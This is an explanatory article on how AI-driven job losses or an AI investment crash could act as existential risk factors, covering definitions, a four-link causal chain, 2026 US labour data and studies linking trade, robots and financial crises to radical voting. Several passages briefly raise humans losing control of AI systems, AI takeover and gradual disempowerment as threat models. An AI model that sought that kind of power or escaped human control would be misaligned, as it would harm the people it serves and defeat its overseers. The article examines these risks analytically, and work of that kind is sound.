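# How job losses and economic shocks from AI could raise existential risk

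## What does it mean to say that job losses could raise existential risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may put many people out of work. Some researchers argue that mass unemployment, or a financial crash triggered by AI, could also make it more likely that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This argument connects two debates that have mostly been separate, one about jobs and the other about whether advanced AI could end human civilisation.

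Job losses and existential risk came up together in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* of the hearing (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

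Altman's sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post about extinction that does not mention jobs. The post argues that a machine far more capable than people could wipe them out without being hostile to them, while pursuing an unrelated goal that requires the resources they use. At the hearing, though, Altman answered Blumenthal's question as one about jobs. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside him, objected that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

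Many people on Twitter mocked Blumenthal's remark. Jess Whittlestone, who recalled the episode about two years later in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, thinks the mockery was reasonable. Researchers usually treat job losses and existential risk as separate subjects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how they distinguish existential risks from "social" risks, such as biased software, disinformation and the displacement of workers, by how widely a harm spreads and whether people can recover from it. Under that classification, Blumenthal had confused a social risk with an existential one.

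On second thought, Whittlestone suggests, job losses and existential risk may be more closely connected than the joke implied. If AI came to do almost all work, people might have so little power that they no longer controlled the resources they need to survive. Blumenthal was still wrong about what Altman meant, but whether job losses could pose an existential threat depends partly on what "existential" covers.

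### Risks and risk factors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it more briefly as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's definition.

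Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord described two others: a collapse so complete that the survivors and their descendants live as foragers forever, and a totalitarian world regime that nobody can ever escape. People survive in both, but these outcomes are existential because humanity can never recover from them. Unemployment alone falls far short of this. The Great Depression ruined millions of lives, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the countries it struck recovered.

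Ord also uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A factor can make a disaster more likely to start, or leave people less able to respond to one. His main example is war between great powers, which might well leave enough survivors to rebuild but could still raise existential risk. States developed the atomic bomb during the last such war, the friction that followed drove the build-up of nuclear arsenals, and a new war could push governments to use those weapons or invent worse ones. Ord guessed that ruling out great-power war for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk.

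Public health uses the same pair of ideas. Doctors count deaths from cancer and from heart disease, and they also ask how many of those deaths would not happen if nobody smoked. Smoking kills people by causing several diseases, though it is not a disease itself.

The same thing can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord thinks climate change has a small chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly and a larger indirect effect, because a century of disputes over who should do what would leave countries less prepared for everything else. He also told Fitch, without giving an estimate, that mass unemployment could be a risk factor if AI automates intellectual as well as physical labour and leaves little for humans to do.

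### From lost jobs to catastrophe in four links

Ord's remark skips most of the steps. Other authors supply some of the rest, and the whole argument runs like this:

1. AI causes an economic shock, meaning a fast, large loss of jobs, income or asset values. It may come through labour displacement, where firms dismiss people or never hire them because AI does the work, or through a collapse of investment in AI.
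2. The shock damages politics. People lose institutional trust, which is their belief that government, courts, elections and regulators work and deserve to be obeyed, and some of them turn to radical movements or to violence.
3. Governments in that state oversee AI badly. Their regulators lose regulatory capacity: the money, staff, expertise, legal powers and political backing that let a regulator act.
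4. Weaker oversight makes a catastrophe more likely. Humans may lose control of AI systems, someone may use those systems to do irreparable harm, or society may break down beyond repair.

Ord uses a historical analogy to explain how unemployment could affect politics. Nations that do not know how to support citizens without wages might consider radical policies, and opportunistic politicians might demand them. He recalls the twentieth century's experiments with communism and totalitarianism and wonders what new ideologies might emerge this time. He expects tension both within and between countries. He presents all of this as conjecture.

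Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how political damage could weaken a government's response to danger. When the public polarises, its representatives do too, and they stop compromising, which makes it harder to pass laws on pressing problems. Less informed voters are easier targets for disinformation, which further erodes trust in democratic institutions. Companies may gain lobbying power over the state. Emergencies also draw attention away from slower dangers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some writers warned that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. A jobs crisis could similarly distract governments from supervising AI.

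But the polarisation in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument comes from social media and its recommendation software. Their diagram shows seven kinds of causal path from present-day AI to existential risk, including arms races, surveillance and corporate lobbying, but none is about job losses. Their position paper proposes a hypothesis, so even the steps it covers are plausible mechanisms rather than measured effects. An argument that starts with unemployment needs separate evidence that unemployment polarises politics as they think social media does.

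The last step assumes that capable AI is dangerous partly because of the pressures on the people who build it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the incentives also had to change. Changing them is normally the job of legislatures, agencies and courts, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the biggest obstacle in practice is regulators' lack of resources and competence.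 If regulators already lack both, a political crisis would not have to weaken them much further to leave them unable to do that job. The fear is that the same commercial pressure will then affect how companies build systems whose failures nobody can undo.

Any of the links may fail. People who lose their jobs may find others, as Altman told the senators they would. Marcus thought AI would eventually break the historical pattern of workers finding new jobs, but he said nobody knew whether it would take ten years or a hundred. Voters who lose work to AI may demand stricter control of it, and in that case the shock would make a catastrophe less likely.

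### The direct route

Job losses could also lead to catastrophe by weakening ordinary people's economic power, even without riots, demagogues or an underfunded regulator. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives people power over both. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, people lose that power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could in this way slowly and irreversibly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture.

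Whittlestone builds on their argument and lists some of the assumptions it depends on. AI has to become better than people at most cognitive tasks. Firms then have to actually automate a large majority of valuable work, and humans have to fail to keep some high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. She calls these assumptions debatable, though not unreasonable given current trends.

The four-link chain depends on how fast jobs disappear, while the direct route depends on how much work AI eventually takes over. Losing one job in ten within two years might be enough to start the chain if politics were already fragile, even though people would still be doing most of the work. The direct route could unfold over decades without a crash or a spike in unemployment, and with everyone well fed. Slow, orderly automation of nearly all work would therefore reassure someone worried about the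 chain but alarm someone worried about the direct route.

A catastrophe this gradual seems to fit Ord's definition well enough, because if humanity's potential is permanently lost, it matters little how long the loss took. Kasirzadeh does quote him as understanding a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", and a handover that takes forty years may contain no such event. But *The Precipice* also has a passage, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces, on the danger of a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which AI systems receive an ever-larger share of power.

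### Three claims that people run together

Calling job losses an existential risk could mean that job loss is itself existential. On this view, if human work is no longer needed, humanity has already lost its say over the future or soon will. This direct route would require near-total displacement of human workers.

A more modest claim is that job loss raises the chance of some other catastrophe, such as a war or an AI takeover. That would make job loss a risk factor in Ord's sense, and the four-link chain is an attempt to explain how.

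Job loss and catastrophe may also simply share a cause. Ord comes close to this view when he tells Fitch about a 2016 survey of more than three hundred machine-learning researchers, who on average put a 50 percent chance on AI doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. An AI system that outperformed workers at almost everything, Ord says, would have surpassed humans in cognitive ability, and one would have to ask how humanity could remain in control. The same ability that would let the system replace workers would also make it hard to control. On this view, unemployment is a warning sign but causes none of the danger, so preventing job losses alone would not reduce the risk.

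All three claims could be true together, but they lead to different remedies. Suppose a government permanently replaced all lost wages and the public stayed calm. If job loss is dangerous because it destabilizes politics, the danger would largely pass. If job loss and catastrophe only share a cause, the payments would not reduce the risk, because the AI systems would be as capable as before. If the danger is that people lose leverage when they lose their jobs, the payments would make them comfortable but would not restore that leverage. Whittlestone makes this point about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, which addresses how people without jobs get money but not how they keep power.

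Suppose instead that the government forbade firms to replace workers, while AI companies went on building more capable systems. People would keep their jobs and their leverage, and job losses would not disrupt politics, but the danger from the systems themselves would remain.

The claims also need different evidence. A study that found more votes for extremist parties in towns with mass layoffs would support part of the case that job loss is a risk factor, but it would be almost no evidence of whether people keep their influence once AI does nearly all the work, or whether anyone can control a system that capable.

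### Where the idea came from

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI poses structural risks as well as risks from misuse and accidents. A structural risk arises when a technology works as intended but still does harm by changing the situation people act in, as railway timetables may have helped to bring on the First World War. They mentioned labour displacement as one of several examples. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that existing AI could be a risk factor in Ord's sense, even without human-level intelligence. In 2024 Kasirzadeh used the term accumulative risk for existential risk that builds up through many smaller, interacting harms, and she too listed the displacement of workers among those harms. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made the replacement of human labour and thought central to their argument.

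## How large is the economic shock from AI, and how large could it become?

The two kinds of economic shock from AI, job displacement and a financial crash, have nearly opposite causes. Firms displace workers if AI works well. A crash happens if investors pay for more AI than customers turn out to want, so that share prices fall, lenders lose money and construction stops. If AI disappointed investors badly, a crash could happen with hardly any displacement. Both shocks could also happen together, because AI might replace many workers while competition between AI companies kept prices too low to repay the investment.

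By the end of 2026, neither had happened on a large scale in the United States, although AI may have begun to displace young workers in some occupations.

### The job market as a whole

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates of jobs added in the two previous months, from 165,000 (*The Employment Situation*, 2026) to 144,000 for October and from 60,000 to 3,000 for September.

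These are small numbers in a labour force of about 170 million. In 2025 employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month, and *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes this weak hiring to uncertainty over President Trump's trade policies. The average rose to 67,000 over the twelve months before November 2026, according to *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (International Business Times UK). So hiring is still slow, but it recovered somewhat while AI systems were becoming much more capable.

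The low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than usual. The labour force shrank by about a million people in a year as older workers retired and the government restricted immigration. People who stop looking for work also no longer count as unemployed. Economists now think between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

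Dismissals, however, are rare. In late November first-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years. Mass layoffs caused by AI would push these claims up, but a hiring freeze would not, and hiring is weak. Employers had 7.7 million open jobs in October and were slow to fill them, partly because they were unsure about AI and the war with Iran. The Standard describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

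REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, while employment in information and in professional services barely changed in November. Banks cut staff for many reasons, so an industry total doesn't show whether AI is the cause. Researchers need to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it cannot.

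### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and split them into five groups. They then track employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

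The paper finds no economy-wide job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the others, so employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been, which is the paper's headline figure. Older workers show no comparable gap.

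This change is large for the people concerned, but its effect on the economy is small. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would amount to roughly 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of the group worked in exposed occupations in 2022.

Two details make AI a plausible cause. The losses came from firms hiring fewer young people, while dismissals did not rise. The losses were also largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this distinction from Anthropic's published data on how people use its AI model, Claude.

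Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say that they have not estimated the effect of AI. They also report results that weaken the case:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later decline only undid that boom. They estimate that the exposed group's relative position fell by about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak, and that 13 of those points returned it to where it had been in 2018 and 2019.
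- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the authors compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers halves, from 18 points to 9. That might mean that something else went wrong for educated workers, or that AI is best at exactly what universities teach.
- The pattern is much fainter in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero.

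The national survey raises the most serious of these problems, because the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the payroll gap has kept growing.

### Could remote work be the cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have blamed AI for a drop in entry-level hiring that working from home caused. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching others, and both are harder when the team is at home, so a firm with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The jobs that people can do from home are also mostly the jobs that AI can help with. The correlation between occupations' rankings on the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

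Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they include both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

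The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could hardly have caused the initial drop.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test on the payroll data but found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They also looked at jobs that people cannot do from home. Among these jobs too, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the ones exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work cannot easily explain. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, so the disagreement may partly come from measurement.

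This dispute affects estimates of how large a future shock could be. If remote work is the main cause, better management could bring junior hiring back, as Lambert and Schindler hope, and the decline is weak evidence about AI's effects. If AI is the main cause, older workers may also be affected as the systems improve. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects from AI, and their data end in 2025.

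### Graduates looking for work

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Unemployment should have risen if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. They chose 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. The government's monthly household survey also showed no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either.

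Their result is compatible with the 19 percent gap. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but does not count as unemployed. This may be happening to some graduates. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42 percent of recent graduates were underemployed in mid-2026, meaning they had jobs that do not usually require a degree.

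Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026*, takes this as a sign that AI is probably not responsible, since graduates are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This reasoning holds only if AI would hurt graduates most, but *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the number of graduates in exposed occupations rose and that the losses fell on young workers without degrees. If that is right, rising unemployment among non-graduates is not evidence against an AI effect.

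Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a national study in Denmark that found no visible effect on total employment. It also describes a study of freelancers on an online platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research on 110 economies that found job advertisements fell for occupations exposed to AI, but no more for junior posts than for senior ones.

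The share of firms using AI limits how many job losses it could have caused. A Census Bureau survey found that just 3.7 percent of US firms used AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, an economic policy group, which makes it hard to blame AI for much of what happened to graduates before then. Use has spread considerably since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that nearly half of workers now say in surveys that they use AI, and firms' median monthly spending on AI per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. But a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts as a user, and her employer may not have changed how many people it hires.

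### Why AI can take over tasks without ending jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them. Suppose a firm's ten tax advisers each prepare 100 returns a year, or 1,000 in all, and AI then does half the work on each return. Each adviser can now prepare 200. If customers still want 1,000 returns, the firm needs five advisers. If lower prices bring in enough customers for 2,000 returns, all ten keep their jobs. If they bring in enough for 3,000, the firm has to hire five more.

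In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work on each unit, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) for employment to stay the same. That factor rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Growth in demand needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

People might well want ten times as much software if it became cheap, but few would want ten tax returns. Some occupations will therefore shrink long before AI can do everything in them. The customers who save money on tax advice will spend it on something else, though, and whoever sells them that may need staff. Total demand for human work falls only if this second effect fails too, which seems to require several things at once:

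- AI does most of the work in most occupations, so that demand cannot grow fast enough to make up for it.
- AI also does the new work that growth creates, and does it more cheaply than the displaced workers would.
- People spend little of what they save on things they want from another human being, such as care or live music.

Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a 2026 editorial, observes that technological progress has never reduced overall demand for human labour in modern history, but it also explains how AI could be different. AI firms could bid up the price of land and energy until wages no longer bought a decent living, and the owners of capital could spend their income on things that AI and robots make. Demand for human workers would then fall, as demand for horses did after the car arrived. On this account, the damage could appear first in pay, while most people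 still had jobs.

Managers do not yet treat AI as able to do most of the work. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more capacity for a long time, half of them for routine tasks and half for tasks that need judgement and knowledge of the firm. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But the managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger drop for beginners. The drop for experienced people contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would want more of them to supervise the AI. These are stated intentions, which businesses often do not follow.

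### What if the investment collapses?

AI could be useful and still cause a crash if it earned less than investors expected, or if the money came in after the companies' debts fell due. Something similar happened in 2000, when internet companies' share prices collapsed even though the internet went on to change most industries.

The AI investment boom is currently creating jobs. Spending on US data-centre construction, excluding the chips inside, reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of the year, after both had cut jobs in 2025, and Hindustan Times attributes part of these gains to AI. If the boom ended, the first people to lose work would be builders and factory workers, a very different group from the young programmers in the payroll study.

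That direct loss would be modest. Those 196,000 jobs are about 0.1 percent of the labour force, and AI is responsible for only some of them. A crash would do most of its damage through finance. Households whose savings had shrunk would spend less, banks that had lent to AI companies would lend less to everyone, and firms in unrelated industries would then cut staff. Higher interest rates make a crash more likely because they raise the cost of borrowing to build data centres. In early December, economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates within days and again in January.

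However, AI companies do have paying customers. The *Apocalypse* editorial expected Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, to reach $50 billion by the end of June 2026. Sales that high would indicate substantial demand for AI, even if the company made no profit.

*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) argues that governments can manage the financial risk from AI. Mendonca was a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, and Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. They compare the AI industry to banking before 2008 because a few firms dominate it, those firms depend heavily on one another, and a single company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips. Three AI companies have about 88 percent of the market for selling language models to businesses. The Financial Stability Board, an international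 body that monitors threats to the financial system, warned in October 2025 that regulators' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned that AI models are bad at predicting rare events because they learn from the past. Mendonca and Baily want regulators to identify the AI companies that banks cannot do without, make those companies prove they can survive a failure, and test how banks would cope if one went down.

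Their reassurance covers only part of the danger. The measures they propose deal with an AI provider breaking down or many banks' models making the same mistake at once, but would do less about investors having paid too much. Capital rules adopted after 2008 may keep banks from failing when prices fall, but pension funds and households would still be poorer. The plan also depends on regulators acting quickly, which the third link in the chain puts in doubt.

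A crash could also affect existential risk by delaying more capable AI systems. Companies need enormous sums to build these systems and would have to slow down if investors stopped providing the money. The delay might lower the risk even as the political damage from the crash raised it.

### Forecasts, and who makes them

The most alarming forecasts come from AI companies. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years, as Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*. He also warned that AI could eliminate many jobs in law, finance and consulting.

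Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told reporters that AI developers have strong incentives to present their products as transformative, because that encourages other firms to invest in computing. A product that could replace that many lawyers and consultants would also be worth a great deal. But predicting mass unemployment invites taxes and regulation, so a chief executive's self-interest alone does not settle whether his forecast is wrong. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, and unemployment has fallen slightly in about the first third of that period.

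Other business leaders' predictions have been wrong, or at least early. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that graduates in 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession, but Fairlie and Wu found no such spike. Employers are not much better at predicting their own hiring. In autumn 2025, they told a US association that tracks graduate recruitment that they would hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6 percent more.

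Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers eventually and thinks the effect will be temporary. Goldman earns fees from technology companies, which gives it an incentive to be optimistic about AI. Economists in general rely on two centuries in which new technology kept creating work. That record is good, but it includes no machine that could do most mental tasks, and AI's abilities have improved faster than many people predicted.

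Some widely quoted figures describe changes to skills and work activities rather than job losses. Mendonca and Baily cite the World Economic Forum's projection that 39 percent of workers' core skills will be disrupted by 2030, and McKinsey's estimate that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060. As the example of the tax advisers shows, AI could take over half the activities in a job without putting anyone out of work.

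### How fast could it happen?

Amodei and Goldman Sachs differ mostly about timing, and their estimates of how many people would be affected are closer than they sound. Goldman Sachs's estimate of six or seven percent of the labour force is about 11 million workers. Unemployment of 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than now.

The number of people out of work at any moment depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long each takes to find another. If 11 million people lost their jobs to AI over ten years and each needed six months to find a new one, about 550,000 of them would be out of work at any time. Unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which few voters would notice. If the same 11 million lost their jobs within two years, and each search took a year because so many people were looking, unemployment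 would rise by more than three points, to over 7 percent.

So far the pace of change looks ordinary. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that the mix of occupations in the US changed about as fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as it did after the arrival of computers and of the internet, Money reported in October 2025, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The payroll gap for young workers is growing gradually, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

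If firms mainly keep hiring fewer beginners, job losses will stay gradual, because people already in exposed jobs will keep them until they leave. Losses would speed up if firms started dismissing experienced staff. A recession could lead to this, including one that began with a crash in AI shares, because firms short of money would have a reason to try replacing those staff with AI.

Job losses can cause political trouble even when they happen slowly. Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, or about 170,000 a year. The *Apocalypse* editorial notes that the total was no larger than a normal month's layoffs, but credits those losses with helping Donald Trump win office. It adds that the office workers whom AI threatens have more influence than the factory workers had, so politicians might react after fewer job losses.

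## Do job losses and economic crises damage democracy or lead to violence?

The second link in the chain leads from an economic shock to lost trust, radical politics and violence. The usual example is the Great Depression, which helped the Nazis come to power in Germany. But the Depression also left about a quarter of American workers unemployed, and the United States remained a democracy. Hardship evidently affects politics differently in different places, so researchers have studied how much political change it causes and under what conditions.

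Most of this research measures how people vote. A vote for a radical party does not by itself damage democracy, since the party may lose, or win and govern within the law. Researchers have measured trust in institutions less often, and they know least about violence.

### American regions that competed with China

If towns where factories closed later elected more extreme politicians, the closures might be the reason, or those towns might have been older or more rural than others and already shifting toward such politicians. To separate cause from correlation, researchers look for job losses whose causes were unrelated to local politics.

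In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined the political effects of the surge in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, mainly because its factories became far more productive.

The study divides the United States into local labour markets, which are groups of counties that people commute within, and gives each one a score for its exposure to Chinese imports:

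exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the rise in China's share of the US market for its goods)

A town with 5 percent of its workers in furniture would score 1 point if China's share of the furniture market rose by 20 percentage points. A town with the same share of its workers in an industry that China barely entered would score close to zero. Both towns depend on manufacturing to the same degree, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a factory town with a university town.

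Imports can also rise because of changes in the United States. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports from China and American furniture factories may both grow, which would hide the damage from competition. To avoid this problem, Autor and colleagues predicted each place's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture exports to all of them rise at once, the cause is probably in China. Statisticians call such an outside predictor an instrument. The method still works only if furniture towns were not changing politically for some other reason at the same time. The researchers adjusted for each place's population, industries and voting history, but such adjustments can never fully rule that out.

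They then compared a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 13 percentage points more in the more exposed place. Moderate Democrats accounted for most of the corresponding losses. The 13-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about -2 to 28 points.

The reaction also differed by race. In counties where most adults were not white, exposure to imports raised the probability of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points, again mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues caution that splitting the data into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely. But exposed regions also moved away from the centre on other measures. They drew more campaign money from left-wing and right-wing donors but not from moderates,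 and their cable news audience shifted towards Fox News.

In presidential elections the effect was small. The more exposed county gave the Republican candidate about one percentage point more of the vote in 2016 than it otherwise would have. That may still have decided the election. According to the study's calculations, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. This assumes that imports affected the result only through local votes.

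Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They do not claim that Chinese imports created American polarisation, which had been growing since the late 1970s. When voters replace a moderate Democrat with a conservative Republican, democracy is working as designed. Such shifts could raise existential risk only if the people elected weaken the state's ability to oversee AI, or if voters stop accepting election results.

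AI may also provoke a weaker reaction than Chinese imports did. The imports hit particular industries in particular towns, so people could see which factory had closed and why. Autor and colleagues think this helped make trade a political issue. If AI is leading firms to hire fewer young people, those affected are scattered across the country, and many never learn why they weren't hired.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

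Industrial robots are a closer comparison to AI because they do the work themselves. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

It is hard to tell which voters the robots affected. Suppose a robot replaced a welder in 2001, and he was stacking supermarket shelves when a pollster interviewed him in 2006. His current job would make him look safe from robots, although a robot had already cost him his old one. So the study ignores people's current jobs and builds each person's score in three steps:

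1. It estimates how likely someone of that background, in that region, would have been to work in each occupation before robots spread.
2. It weights each occupation by how easily machines can do it.
3. It multiplies the result by how fast the person's country was installing robots that year.

*We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, also used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, much as Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to Germany and Japan.

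People with higher exposure scores were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Those at the 75th percentile were 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three authors taught. That is a large difference, because average support in the sample was only about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

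The study also measured attitudes that matter more directly to the chain than votes do. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. They also had less political self-efficacy, the belief that people like oneself can influence politics.

PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that the researchers see automation as one of many causes of the radical right's rise. Stanig also suspects that displaced workers turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined, and he planned to collect data to test this. If he is right, the same economic shock might have strengthened the left when unions were stronger.

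### Financial crashes and the Nazi vote

A collapse of investment in AI would be a different kind of shock. The broadest evidence comes from Funke, Schularick and Trebesch's *Going to Extremes* (2016), which compared more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. They found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13. They found no similar rise after ordinary recessions.

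One possible reason is that voters treat a recession as bad luck but blame a financial crisis on bankers and the politicians who failed to restrain them. If so, the political effects of an AI crash would depend on how far the losses spread. If share prices fell but banks survived, as in the dot-com crash of 2000, voters might react as they do to a recession. If the government rescued failing banks that had lent to AI companies, they could be much angrier.

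These comparisons isolate the cause less well than the studies of imports and robots do, because a financial crisis hits a whole country at once and often has political causes of its own. The effects may also fade. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that voting in the US Congress becomes more polarised after financial crises, but only temporarily.

The most alarming precedent is Germany. *Climate of Hate*, an article on German hate crimes and far-right voting, reviews several studies of unemployment and the Nazi vote. One analysis of the 1932 elections found that unemployed people tended to vote for extreme parties, including the Communists as well as the Nazis. Another found that unemployment predicted the Nazi vote in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, when the party went from 12 seats in parliament to 107.

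Voting records from the period are by district, so it is hard to tell how the unemployed themselves voted. A district with many jobless people might have voted Nazi because shopkeepers and farmers who still had an income feared losing it, or feared the Communists. Similarly, professionals who still have their jobs might react more strongly to AI than people who have lost theirs to it.

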